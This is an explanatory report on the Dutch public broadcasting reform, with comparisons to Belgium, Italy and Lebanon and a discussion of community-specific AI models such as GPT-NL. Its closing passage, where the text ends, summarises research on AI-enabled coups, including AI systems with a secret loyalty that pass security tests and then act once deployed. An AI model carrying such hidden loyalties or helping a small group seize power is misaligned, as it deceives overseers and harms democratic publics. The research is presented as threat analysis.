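| AVROTROS and PowNed | 373,000 | AVRO, TROS |

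Zwart must first obtain a permanent licence. ON has no partner because the other broadcasters have ruled it out. If the broadcasters cannot agree, the minister may propose a division, and an association that finds no broadcasting house can end up outside the system, according to Villamedia's *Publieke omroep gaat hervormen* (2026). ON may therefore be excluded in 2029 even if it wins its licence case.

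### The case for the bill

Letschert says public broadcasting has too many boards and too much internal competition. She argues that with less of both, it could concentrate on good programmes, journalism and digital services. She calls the present problems urgent in her letter to parliament (1848.nl, *Internetconsultatie wetsvoorstel hervorming landelijke publieke omroep*, 2026). The NPO and the College van Omroepen also consider reform necessary and welcomed the consultation.

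Two earlier inquiries support parts of her argument. In 2023 a government committee under Pieter van Geel concluded that the pillarized structure no longer reflected Dutch society. In 2024 a committee under Martin van Rijn investigated misconduct at the public broadcasters and found that competition between them had contributed to unsafe workplaces. The limits on directors' terms are partly a response to that report. Eppo Bruins, a former media minister, presented a first plan in 2025, with four or five houses and no NTR. After criticism from parliament and the broadcasters, the government chose to merge the NTR with the NOS instead, according to Radiotrefpunt's *Kabinet kiest voor vier omroephuizen en samengaan NOS en NTR* (2026).

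The bill would also reduce the minister's power. Nieuws.nl's *Letschert* (2026) reports that Letschert's successors could no longer intervene against a broadcaster. The media regulator would take on more of that work. In extreme cases, such as financial chaos that a house fails to sort out, it could have the directors removed. According to State Media Monitor, the regulator could order a house to replace its directors or supervisors but could not dismiss them itself.

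This is the best part of the bill on the question of who controls broadcasting. In the 1930s the minister could grant or withdraw a licence and rule on disputed programmes. Under the bill, a hostile minister would have no licence to withdraw. But the government would still propose the budget, and a broadcasting house that depends on public money has good reason to care what the cabinet thinks of it.

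### Criticism of the bill

The regulator agrees that the system needs reform but thinks the bill leaves too much to the broadcasters. Villamedia's *Hervorming publieke omroep* (2026) reports its objections that broadcasters would largely define their own standards and that outsiders would have too little room to spot problems early, including problems with the working culture. The regulator's chair, Amma Asante, cited ON and the Van Rijn committee's findings as reasons for clear rules and a strong supervisor. The regulator also says the bill lacks concrete measures to protect public broadcasting against the growing dominance of online platforms.

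The regulator's point about standards is a good one, especially if membership disappears, although a regulator that asks for more regulation is not neutral. Someone has to hold broadcasters to account, and members, the minister, competitors and the regulator have each helped to do so. The bill removes the role of members and the minister and weakens that of competitors.

Others worry about cultural programmes. The NTR currently has a legal duty to provide them, but the bill would make the houses jointly responsible. The Council for Culture, which advises the government, warned that nobody might then feel responsible, according to NPO Klassiek's *Reacties wetsvoorstel nieuwe publieke omroepbestel stromen binnen op laatste dag inspraak*. Orchestras made the same objection and want the law to give the task explicitly to a broadcaster without members.

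The largest change is perhaps the closing of the system to new broadcasters. Newcomers were also shut out between 1930 and 1965, and some began broadcasting from sea. Under the 1965 rules, conservative Protestants who were unhappy with the NCRV could start the EO and win airtime. If a comparable group appeared in 2035, it could only try to persuade one of the four houses to make programmes for it. Public television matters less now, and the group could publish online without permission, but it would have no share of the public money or the public channels.

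The bill would also bring more internal pluralism. Dommering valued the old system because each association appointed its own managers and could say plainly what it thought. In a house of the EO, the VPRO and Human, one board would oversee programmes for evangelical Protestants, progressive intellectuals and humanists. The three names might survive on screen for years, but the directors would have to balance the three groups' interests, much as the directors of a national broadcaster do. Control would still be divided among four houses and a joint news organisation, rather than held by a single broadcaster like the BBC, but the groups would no longer govern their own broadcasters.

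### Where the bill stands

The public consultation closed on 23 October 2026. The Council of State, which also advises the government on legislation, must examine the bill before it goes to parliament. The lower house expects to debate it in 2027. The government wants the law to take effect in 2028, so the broadcasters can set up the houses in time for 1 January 2029.

Until then the old rules remain in force. The government has extended the current licences by two years, to 31 December 2028, to make time for the reform. According to a notice in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025), preparations for the next licence period must follow the existing law, starting with a date for counting members. If parliament rejects the bill or takes too long, the associations may have to recruit members again.

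## What happened when other countries divided broadcasting among groups?

Belgium, Italy and Lebanon also divided broadcasting among political or religious groups, but none of them gave most of the airtime to membership associations. In Belgium and Italy, parties divided control within a public broadcaster, while the Lebanese cabinet licensed private companies with powerful owners. Comparing these countries with the Netherlands helps show which Dutch results came from dividing the airwaves and which came from other conditions in the Netherlands.

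### Belgium: guests on a national station

Belgium came closest to copying the Dutch. Father Perquin of the KRO spoke to a congress of Flemish Catholics in 1927, and by the end of 1929 they had an association, the KVRO, and their own transmitter. Flemish socialists founded the SAROV in the same year. But a law of 18 June 1930 created a single public institute, the NIR (INR in French), which had to be strictly impartial. The associations could broadcast only as its guests.

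In *Radiostrijd tussen de twee wereldoorlogen*, Putseys (1986) explains why Catholics and socialists settled for this. One reason was money. Juliaan Vandepitte, who advised the Flemish Catholics on radio, thought voluntary contributions like those in the Netherlands could not work in Belgium. The socialist party had failed to set up a national station. Its secretary, Van Roosbroeck, called complete freedom on the air "the private monopoly of the rich" and preferred a state monopoly with guarantees.

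The other reason was language. Belgium, like the Netherlands, had two main wavelengths. Dividing them by conviction, as the Dutch had done, would have required one bilingual Catholic station and one bilingual secular one. Flemish Catholics could not agree among themselves on sharing a station with French speakers, so they accepted one wavelength for each language.

Sources disagree about how much airtime the guest associations had. Goossens writes in *De BRT* that the NIR had to give them a third. The articles of the law that Putseys reprints contain no such fraction, and his figure for 1931 is much lower, with talk by the associations taking up 4.94 per cent and talk by the NIR itself 18.29 per cent. If these are shares of all airtime, as seems likely, the associations had about a fifth of the talk. Goossens may have been thinking of the first division of guest time, which gave the Catholics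 and the socialists a third each.

The guest associations had little protection. The law banned anything that offended other people's convictions, so the NIR censored their texts. Before the elections of late 1932, the Liberal minister Bovesse and his allies on the board quadrupled the airtime of the Flemish Liberal association and doubled that of the French-speaking one, but gave the other associations nothing extra. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the equal shares of 1930 lasted through every change of minister until the war.

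### Belgium: party balance among the staff

The Belgian associations did not get their airtime back after the war. *De politisering van de omroep in Belgie* (1988), a study of the broadcaster's internal records from 1940 to 1960, attributes this to the two largest parties, the Catholics and the socialists, which each hoped to win a majority and with it control of the only broadcaster. Unlike their Dutch counterparts, they saw more to gain from a monopoly than from bringing the associations back.

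At first every party except the communists had the same number of seats on the board. After elections resumed, the division of seats matched the election results as closely as possible, which gave the Catholics about half and the Liberals at most a fifth. Board members saw themselves as their parties' delegates and formed groups much like those in a parliament.

They divided staff jobs among the parties in the same way, because they believed that news could be independent only if every party had its own people in the newsroom. Successive levels of the hierarchy had to go to different parties, so in Flanders a Catholic director-general had a socialist deputy and a Liberal director below them. The 1988 study traced the careers of about 300 people and examined 130 appointments. In every file that could be checked, political balance determined the decision. The minutes consistently described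 only one journalist as having no political label, and he stayed in the same job for fourteen years.

The practice spread because each political appointment created a need for others. If the deputy head of the press office had to be a Liberal and none of the typists next in line for promotion was one, the board would often bring in a Liberal from another department. It then tried to placate the typists with posts elsewhere, perhaps in a technical department where jobs had not been assigned by party until then. By the late 1950s the parties were arguing over typists, set builders and orchestra conductors.

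A 1960 law split the institute into a Flemish and a French-speaking broadcaster. The 1973 Culture Pact then required governing bodies to reflect each party's strength in its language community's assembly, according to *Flemish- and French-Language Television in Belgium in the Face of Globalisation*, by d'Haenens, Antoine and Saeys. The 1988 study argues that the Pact mostly formalised what parties were already doing.

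Under such a rule, a new party can enter quickly. After the 2019 election, the far-right Vlaams Belang took two of the twelve seats on the board of the Flemish broadcaster, VRT, one from the socialists and one from the Christian Democrats. It needed only votes, while Ongehoord Nederland had to recruit 50,000 members. But a board seat gives much less power than a licence. The Brussels Times' *Vlaams Belang takes its place on VRT board* reports that one board member said the board had no direct influence on journalism and did not set the schedule.

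Guest airtime came back on a small scale. Around 2000, VRT had to set aside two ten-minute periods a week for programmes by the parties in the Flemish parliament. Critics said nobody wanted these programmes and that they interfered with VRT's control of its schedule. Voorhoof (2001) reports in *End of Political Broadcasting on Public Radio and Television* that parliament ended the obligation from 1 January 2002. Religious, philosophical and socio-economic associations kept some airtime. A Flemish government decree (Vlaamse regering, 2002) gave them a combined 72 hours and 19 minutes of radio for that year, or about 83 minutes a week. According to a letter at Otheo, VRT's new contract in 2015 replaced the religious and philosophical associations' programmes with VRT's own coverage, which was to draw on the associations' expertise.

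### Italy: a channel for each party

Italians call the division of public posts among parties *lottizzazione*, a word for dividing land into building plots. Until the 1970s the governing parties, led by the Christian Democrats, had great influence over the state broadcaster, RAI, which discriminated against journalists with communist sympathies. In 1974 the Constitutional Court upheld RAI's national monopoly on the condition that the government did not dominate its governing bodies.

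The Italian government had no majority in parliament and needed the Communists' cooperation to pass a reform quickly. Hanretty argues in *The concept of pluralism in the Italian public media* that both sides could support "pluralism" largely because the word was vague. The resulting 1975 law gave each RAI channel its own staff and created separate newsrooms, each with its own director. The Socialist deputy Manca insisted that the aim was a fuller picture of Italian society, not *lottizzazione*.

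In practice, Italy's first channel went to the Christian Democrats and the second to the Socialists, according to Ritimo. A third channel began in 1979. By 1988, the journalist Alberto Ronchey could match the news bulletins on the three channels to the Christian Democrats, the Socialists and the Communists respectively.

This gave the Communists a place in a broadcaster that had kept their sympathisers out. It also made party affiliation matter throughout RAI. Staff joked that RAI would hire one Christian Democrat, one Socialist, one Communist and one person who was good at the job. Manca, who later became RAI's president, said in 1994 that the practice had worked very well at first but eventually extended even to the doormen.

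Each party wanted its own bulletin, so the channels ran similar news programmes at similar times, though often with different stories. Ronchey objected that three distorting mirrors do not add up to an accurate one. This objection is also a problem for Dommering's defence of the Dutch system.

Hanretty thinks the practice did the most damage to journalists' credibility. Once everyone assumed that reporters' politics determined their reporting, journalists seemed dishonest if they denied having political views and biased if they admitted to them. This made it hard to develop professional standards that all sides would trust. He draws on parliamentary debates and newspaper articles, which are good evidence of how politicians and journalists saw RAI but weaker evidence of how biased its news was.

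The arrangement depended on stable parties. When the old party system collapsed in the early 1990s, two rival coalitions replaced it, and whichever won an election felt entitled to most of the posts. In June 1994 Silvio Berlusconi, the new prime minister, called it anomalous for a public broadcaster to go against the majority. The losing side wanted enough posts to block decisions.

Roberto Zaccaria, RAI's president from 1998, defended its record with a formula that gave government institutions, the parliamentary majority and the opposition a third of screen time each. The opposition replied that ministers were party politicians too, so the government's side was getting two-thirds. No formula won general acceptance. Bagnariol concludes that reforms meant to make RAI independent entrenched *lottizzazione* and left the broadcaster highly vulnerable to political control.

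Outsiders could also broadcast through private stations, which the Constitutional Court had allowed in the second half of the 1970s. Berlusconi built a private television business before entering politics, so by 1994 the division of RAI covered only part of what Italians watched.

### Lebanon: licences for the leaders' stations

Private stations multiplied during Lebanon's civil war of 1975 to 1990, although only the state's radio and television had licences. A law of 4 November 1994 ended the state's monopoly. According to Media Ownership Monitor's *Law and Practice*, the law also barred anyone from holding more than 10 per cent of a station or shares in more than one.

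By June 1996, 63 radio and television stations had applied for licences. On 17 September the cabinet licensed four television stations, whose owners appear in Human Rights Watch's *Implementation of the Broadcasting Law*:

- Future Television reportedly belonged to relatives and associates of the prime minister, Rafiq Hariri, a Sunni Muslim.
- NBN was a project of the speaker of parliament, Nabih Berri, a Shia Muslim.
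- MTV belonged to Gabriel Murr, an Orthodox Christian and brother of the interior minister, along with several ministers and other shareholders.
- LBCI had begun as the station of a Christian militia, and its owners now reportedly included several pro-Syrian politicians.

Syria had troops in Lebanon and great influence over its politics. The Independent wrote at the time that each major religious and political faction had received a piece of the "audio-visual pie". Members of the council that reviewed the applications called it a coincidence that stations close to leading politicians had done so well, but the head of the information ministry's staff admitted that the choice was partly political. NBN was licensed although it was not on the air. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Reaction in Lebanon*, Henry Sfair, whose station ICN had been refused, asked how NBN could meet the technical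 rules when it did not exist. The council's president answered that licensed stations had a year to comply.

Lijphart had counted Lebanon among the countries where group leaders shared power, and its broadcasting licences benefited those leaders more than their groups. The cabinet refused to license any station belonging to the Catholic patriarchs and bishops, although it licensed two stations with Christian owners. It also refused licences to NTV and ICN, which were both critical of Hariri.

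The licensed stations could carry at most 280 hours of locally produced news a year, about 46 minutes a day, and needed official permission to show political gatherings live. Unlicensed stations could carry no news or political programmes. The government first told them to close by 30 November 1996 and then let them stay on the air, but without news they lost advertising and much of their audience.

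A few stations got exceptions with help from powerful politicians. Hizballah's station, Manar, resumed within weeks, though its news and political programmes could cover only resistance to Israel. A Hizballah spokesman said the Syrian president had intervened. Supporters of the Catholic station Télé-Lumière said that Lebanon's president had obtained twelve hours a day for it on the state channel, and that a Shia and a Sunni body would share the other twelve. This plan resembled Dutch airtime sharing, but it depended on the president's favour.

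Even a licensed station could be closed if its owner fell out with those in power. According to Media Landscapes, the authorities closed MTV in 2002 under strong Syrian pressure, and it did not return until 2009, four years after Syrian troops had left. Some excluded stations were eventually admitted. Media Ownership Monitor lists Manar and Al Jadeed (formerly NTV) among six politically affiliated private stations held by one party and at least nine prominent families.

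### Design or Dutch conditions?

Party labels seem to have spread to typists and doormen in Belgium and Italy because several parties shared one employer, so each appointment affected the balance between them. In the Netherlands, the KRO also preferred to hire Catholics, but it did not have to bargain with VARA over a typist. However, Belgian and Italian parties were used to sharing out posts elsewhere in the public sector, while the Dutch civil service stayed fairly free of the pillars. Those habits could have produced the same result under a different broadcasting system.

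Listeners' willingness to pay was more clearly particular to the Netherlands. The Flemish Catholics had an association and a transmitter in 1929, but they did not expect enough money from listeners to keep going alone. Without members' contributions, the Dutch associations might also have had to depend on a state station for airtime.

In all four countries, the groups already in power kept some outsiders off the air. But dividing the airwaves did not necessarily cause this, since RAI had discriminated against communists before the parties divided it, and the division let the communists in.

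Four cases are too few to support firm conclusions. The countries differed in language, party system and foreign interference as well as in broadcasting rules, and the Belgians already knew of the Dutch example. The table compares the rules and what happened under them when groups grew or shrank.

| Country | Who held the right to broadcast | How shares were set | Who could enter | What happened when groups' strength changed |
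|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Associations | Equal shares for the four large associations from 1930; membership classes from 1965 | Almost nobody new until 1965, then associations with enough members | No effect on shares until 1965; after that, hours changed at membership thresholds |
| Belgium | One public institute, later one for each main language community; associations as guests | Guest time at the discretion of the institute and the minister; board seats by election results after the war | Parties that won seats in parliament; recognised associations as guests | Board seats moved with election results |
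| Italy | RAI, with channels informally tied to parties; private owners from the late 1970s | Bargaining among the parties | Parties whose cooperation the others needed; private stations outside RAI | The Communists gained a channel; after the early 1990s the parties could not agree on shares |
| Lebanon | Private companies, alongside the state broadcaster | Cabinet decisions, with no published formula | Mostly stations with ties to leading politicians | Some excluded stations later found a place; MTV closed in 2002 and returned in 2009 |

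## Could each social group have its own AI model?

The closest AI equivalent to a pillar's broadcaster would be a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) whose answers reflect one community's values. A Catholic school might use a model that explains marriage as the church understands it, and a humanist association might use a different one. AI researchers rarely mention Dutch broadcasting, so this comparison is an inference. It also covers only the values in a model's answers. A community could have its own model and still have no say over the most powerful systems.

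Dutch broadcasting associations had to share two radio stations, but there is no similar limit on the number of AI models. A group that wants its own model mainly needs money, skilled people and suppliers for whatever it cannot make itself.

### Three ways to build a community model

The most independent way for a group to have its own model is to train one from scratch. GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch model, gives an idea of the resources this requires. Slides by GPT-NL (2026) describe a model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) between 16 June and 15 December 2025, using 88 Nvidia H100 chips in the national supercomputer. The project had 13.5 million euros and a team of about 25, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*.

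After this stage the model could continue a text but was not much use for answering questions. In an example from the slides, the model was asked when *The Godfather* first came out. It gave the right year, 1972, and then listed every second year into the 1990s. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers.

The first stage of GPT-NL's training took three passes through the data, each lasting about six weeks. The second stage, fine-tuning, took 32 chips about 12 hours. The first stage used roughly 750 times as many chip-hours. At an assumed rent of three dollars per chip-hour, the computing would cost almost $900,000 for the first stage and less than $1,200 for the second.

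A community can therefore save most of the money by only fine-tuning an open model, whose weights (the finished parameters) anyone can download. A model larger than GPT-NL would cost more to fine-tune. People also have to write or collect the examples, which may be harder than paying for the chips. GPT-NL's annotators had produced about 10,000 examples, which is "quite small" according to the slides, and their simplified texts were not good enough.

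The cheapest way is for a group to write instructions for a company's existing model. The instructions describe the group's beliefs and how it wants questions answered, and the software adds them to every conversation. Beyond the time spent writing, the group pays little more than the company's normal fees.

| Method | Cost | What the group controls | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
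| Training from scratch | GPT-NL: €13.5 million and about 25 people | The training data, all later training and the weights | Chips, a supercomputer and large amounts of text |
| Fine-tuning an open model | For a model of GPT-NL's size, 32 chips for 12 hours, plus the work on examples | The fine-tuning and the resulting weights | The original model and its successors; chips or a hosting company |
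| Instructions for a company's model | Writing time and usage fees | The instructions | The model itself, which the company can change, restrict or withdraw |

A group that writes instructions for a company's model is in much the same position as the Belgian associations that broadcast as guests of the national institute, because the company's own rules still apply. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on “Woke AI”*, report that models still block some lawful discussions, for example of the right to abortion, which a church or a humanist association would want its model to discuss.

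Open models give a group more freedom, and they are becoming easier to use. Since 1 December 2026, the German company Hetzner has run four of them in its European data centres, according to WATTBA's *Hetzner verhuurt open AI-modellen vanuit Europa, goedkoper dan de maker zelf* (2026). One is GLM 5.3, a strong programming model that Hetzner offers for less than its Chinese maker, Z.ai. A Dutch association could use it under European rules, but would still depend on Z.ai for a better version. It would also inherit anything Z.ai's training had put into the model, including anything hidden. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) explains that GPT-NL's team started from scratch partly so that it could trace and justify every piece of data.

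### One model for everyone, or one for each group?

A single model that represents many views would provide internal pluralism, as the BBC does, while separate models for separate groups would provide external pluralism. *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, an article in the Indiana Law Journal, supports both. It argues that language models tend to give mainstream answers and may narrow their users' view of the world. Its remedies include designing each system to show users more than one view, and encouraging a varied market where they can get "Second (AI) Opinions".

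Researchers call the wider aim pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with training every model on a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. Many papers use three standards that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024:

- An Overton model sets out the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
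- A steerable model answers from whichever perspective someone asks for.
- A distributional model gives different answers as often as people in a given population would.

A steerable model can resemble external pluralism in that a Catholic and a socialist get different answers, but if one company owns it, that company decides which perspectives to offer and how to describe them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes variety in a system's outputs from "procedural" pluralism, in which the people affected have authority over how the system works. The KRO's Catholic leaders had this kind of authority over their broadcaster, though ordinary Catholics had little.

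Some designs combine the two. In 2024, Feng and colleagues proposed a central model that consults a pool of smaller models, each representing a community. To match a whole population, the central model weights the communities by size, for example by the proportions of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Whoever sets those weights must choose between equal shares and shares in proportion to membership, as Reymer had to in 1930.

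*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. It instead uses survey-style data showing how people's values are distributed on each question. Such data are a sensible way to check a model against a population, but using them does not give communities control over the model.

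### Experiments with group values

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of getting one model to answer from a given perspective, most of which had the model write out its reasoning first. The methods included instructions alone, fine-tuning on reasoning written by people or a model, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning worked best, with only a slight increase in offensive language. It also did better than Feng and colleagues' pool of community models.

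If this result holds up, a group does not need a separate model to get answers that fit its views. The case for separate models would then have to be about control. A company that trains its model to give good Catholic answers can stop, and Catholics could only complain or go elsewhere. But the comparison covered only one design from 2024, and a pool built from today's open models might do better.

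Another technique, activation steering, changes the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer, without changing its weights. Researchers shift these numbers in a direction associated with a particular value. *VISPA* (2026) selects the values relevant to a question, then steers towards them. It tested several versions of this method on two small Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the versions ranked in broadly the same order on both.

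*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that when such methods steer a model towards several values at once, the effect meant for one value leaks into the others, and the model may simply become more opinionated about everything. The paper measures this with a "net steering effect", which is near zero if all values rise equally and positive if the intended value rises more than the rest. The existing methods lacked this specific control, and the paper proposes a method meant to provide it. Without it, a church that wanted more emphasis on duties to future generations might also get stronger opinions on punishment or property.

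A model trained on people's judgments also depends on how those judgments are collected and used. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that a model's behaviour changed with who rated its answers, the rating scale, the method of combining disagreements and the training method. So a community could agree on who its members are and still get different models, depending on whether its technicians averaged the ratings or took a majority vote.

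Mushkani describes a case in which this may have mattered. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. The training used majority votes to turn judgments on several criteria into a single preference, which discarded some of what participants had said. Raters preferred the new model's images more often than the original's, but they rated many comparisons neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral answer may hide a disagreement, or mean that a picture does not show enough to judge.

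### Chatbots and the Dutch election of 2025

In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. It compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, online tools that match people's opinions with party positions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases. The PVV came first in 30 per cent, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 per cent.

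One chatbot chose these two parties in more than 80 per cent of cases. If all four chatbots were tested on the same number of cases, the other three must have averaged about half or less, so the problem varied widely between chatbots.

The chatbots almost never recommended the BBB, the CDA, the SGP or DENK, even when the user's views matched one of them exactly. The CDA was formed in 1980 by a merger of the Catholic party and the two main Protestant parties, and the SGP is orthodox Protestant. People whose views were closest to the old religious pillars therefore got some of the worst advice.

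The chatbots came from several companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, so competition had not prevented narrow results. But the test is weak evidence that the models favour the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. According to DutchNews.nl, they tended to match right-wing preferences with the PVV and left-wing ones with GroenLinks-PvdA. Perhaps they separated left from right but were poor at distinguishing parties on the same side.

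If so, better information about the parties would help more than a model for each community. StemWijzer gives everyone that information through one tool, which is a good example of internal pluralism. However, the test judged whether a match was correct by comparing it with the results of the established tools.

The authority asked companies to prevent people from using chatbots for voting advice, and said that systems giving such advice should meet the European Union's strict rules for high-risk AI. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work at a free-speech think tank, disagreed. They asked why a chatbot should be more neutral than a partisan newspaper, and how anyone could measure neutrality without bias. They want regulators to promote open models and a market in which people can choose between models with different cultural assumptions. They think this would also make it harder for any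 one company or authority to use AI for political ends.

The comparison with newspapers leaves out one of the authority's main complaints, that chatbots appear neutral when they are not. Readers of a socialist newspaper generally know it is socialist. A model openly belonging to a Catholic or socialist association would address this complaint better than an unlabelled model, for the same reason that Dommering preferred associations that said plainly what they thought.

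It is less clear that a freer market would produce such models. The TROS, which offered light entertainment, was the most successful newcomer to Dutch broadcasting after 1965. AI companies with many customers may also prefer models that offend nobody. Communities would probably have to organise and pay for their own models.

### GPT-NL

The Dutch government has paid for a national model, GPT-NL, which began in late 2023 as a project of TNO (an applied research organisation), SURF (the IT cooperative of Dutch educational and research institutions) and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) lists transparency, reliability and digital independence among the reasons for supporting it. *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* (van der Meulen, 2026) adds the cultural reason that commercial models, though they write good Dutch, learned mostly from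 English text and tend to reflect an English-speaking view of subjects such as politics and gender.

The project's values are mainly about how to build a model. The team used lawfully acquired text. According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the team also removed e-mail addresses and telephone numbers and made special filters for information about public figures. These measures do not determine what a model should say about euthanasia or religious schools.

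On questions like these, the TNO researchers Barbereau and Dom relied on the data. In their 2024 paper *GPT-NL*, they expected text from voluntary providers to represent Dutch society and so prevent bias. This seems optimistic, because organisations that volunteer text are not a random sample of the country, and even a model trained on a representative sample would probably follow the majority where the Dutch disagree.

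The largest providers include the commercial news publishers, whose articles were expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. The ANP, which supplied all the pillars with radio news in the 1930s, joined them, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The national library, KB, supplied older, out-of-copyright works. Providers receive part of the revenue and, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*, have a say in the model's future through a Content Board.

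The Content Board gives influence to organisations that own text rather than to communities or users. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an index of AI pluralism that gives an advisory board credit only if it has a published charter and member list, meets regularly and produces documented results. By that standard, the Content Board's value depends on whether outsiders can see what it has changed.

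GPT-NL also shows how much capability a group may give up by building a model from scratch. In an earlier presentation, the GPT-NL team set a target of at least the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, or the smallest version of Llama 2, from 2023. Computer Weekly reports that GPT-NL already summarises better than GPT-3. It can handle only about 3,000 words at a time. The team is aiming at particular uses in government, health care and similar fields, and does not intend to compete with the leading models.

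Five organisations began trials of the model in early 2026. The interior ministry paid for three of them, including a test with Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use. TNO and the forensic institute ran the other two. In September, van der Meulen wrote that only a few selected users were testing the model. A Catholic or Muslim association that wanted its own model would have to raise the money without a ministry's help, and its members might still prefer ChatGPT.

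A group could instead ask to license GPT-NL's weights and adapt them, as the forensic institute is already doing by fine-tuning the model on its own data. The group would then have a base model with known Dutch sources, though a much weaker one than the best open models.

### The Taiwanese proposal

In a short speech in the Taiwanese archive SayIt, the speaker proposes leaving this kind of adaptation to communities. Taiwan has 16 indigenous nations, which the speaker describes as sovereign in some sense. Each group would fine-tune its own small model, so that "a huge national or corporate headquarters" would not decide for everyone. The speaker calls this "Plurality, or horizontal alignment".

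This is closer to the Dutch pillars than GPT-NL is. The nations are already communities without a model, much as Dutch Catholics already had schools and unions when they founded the KRO. Fine-tuning would keep computing costs low, and a small model could run on a community's own equipment.

The speech describes an aim but gives no results. A nation with few written texts in its language may have trouble finding enough examples, and a small model may answer badly in that language whatever values it has learned. Tests such as *CommunityBench* (2026), which measures how well models match particular communities, could help to evaluate such a model, but members of each nation would still have to judge whether the test included the right questions.

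### Closed worlds of opinion

A Catholic who used only a Catholic model might rarely hear a good argument against Catholic teaching. Dutch radio listeners at least came across other pillars' programmes, but a conversation with a chatbot is private and can continue for hours without the user hearing from another group.

However, people can switch models in seconds, and those who use a general chatbot today may already be getting a narrow range of views without realising it. A community model could also give its own answer and fairly explain what others believe, as *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* recommends for AI systems in general. This would be easy to include in the model's instructions, although a leader like Perquin probably would not have asked for it.

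Nobody can recreate the audience that Dutch broadcasters shared when there was only one television channel. It is an open question whether people with community models would seek second opinions, but trials could answer it fairly cheaply.

### Who speaks for the group?

After the Pope ruled against the pill in 1968, answers from a Catholic model trained on church documents would have opposed contraception, while answers from one trained on surveys of Dutch Catholics would often have accepted it. Either model could have been called Catholic, so somebody would have had to choose between them.

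Developers can also simulate feedback instead of asking a group's leaders or members. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a dataset of generated feedback from 1,500 simulated users with invented personalities. Such data is useful for testing methods, but a community has little reason to accept invented members as its representatives.

The best protection for dissenters may be the ability to leave. The conservative Protestants who founded the EO needed 15,000 members to get on the air. A similar group could now fine-tune an open model for perhaps a few thousand dollars, if it had the skills and the training examples. Members who stay need rights inside the group, such as a vote on the sources and a way to challenge particular answers. Most would probably not use those rights, since members of the Dutch broadcasting associations generally left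 decisions to the boards.

### People with several groups or none

Most people now belong to what van Dam calls "light" communities, and many belong to several. A Muslim trade unionist might want to consult one group's model about prayer and another's about wages. A steerable model could combine perspectives to suit each person, if researchers can adjust one value without changing others. But an association with 100,000 members might be able to bargain with the company that owns the model, which a person adjusting settings alone can't do.

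People without a group could keep using general models. But if governments paid for community models, officials would have to decide which communities qualified for funding, and a small group without political allies might do as badly as the freethinkers did in the 1930s. As with the bargain of 1917 in Daalder's account, subsidies might also strengthen the divisions they were meant to reflect, by encouraging people to organise by religion or ethnicity when they otherwise would not.

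### Rules that every model must share

Some requests, such as one for help making a biological weapon, are too dangerous to answer, whatever a community's values. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove those safeguards on purpose.

Most communities would probably accept a short list of common prohibitions, but the list could grow. The Radio Control Commission, for example, soon went from protecting public order to refusing slang and advertisements for books. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt have a similar worry about a voluntary European code for AI companies. The code lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content among possible risks, and they think such words could cover legitimate opinions on immigration or gender.

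A list limited to specific physical harms would leave more room for disagreement about values. The Broadcasting Act of 1967 mostly provided for supervision of programmes after they were broadcast, but supervision only after release would not be enough for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Someone would have to test such a model before its release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Through the licence, GPT-NL's team at least knows who is using the model. A small community model probably needs fewer checks, since it adds little to what people can already find, but communities that started from more capable models would need stricter ones.

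## Would dividing access to powerful AI keep one actor from taking control?

A share of airtime let a pillar speak to the public. VARA, the socialist broadcaster, could call on workers to unite, but nothing happened unless workers listened and acted. An AI system that carries out orders can do part of the work itself, so whoever controls it also gains the power to act. A church that fine-tunes its own small model gains little of that power while someone else controls the strongest systems.

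### A coup without supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running afterwards, and any of these people could refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

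The report describes three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people running an AI company build systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once they are in service.
- A few senior people in a company or government get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at strategy, hacking, weapons design or persuasion. They use it to build up their power until they can take over.

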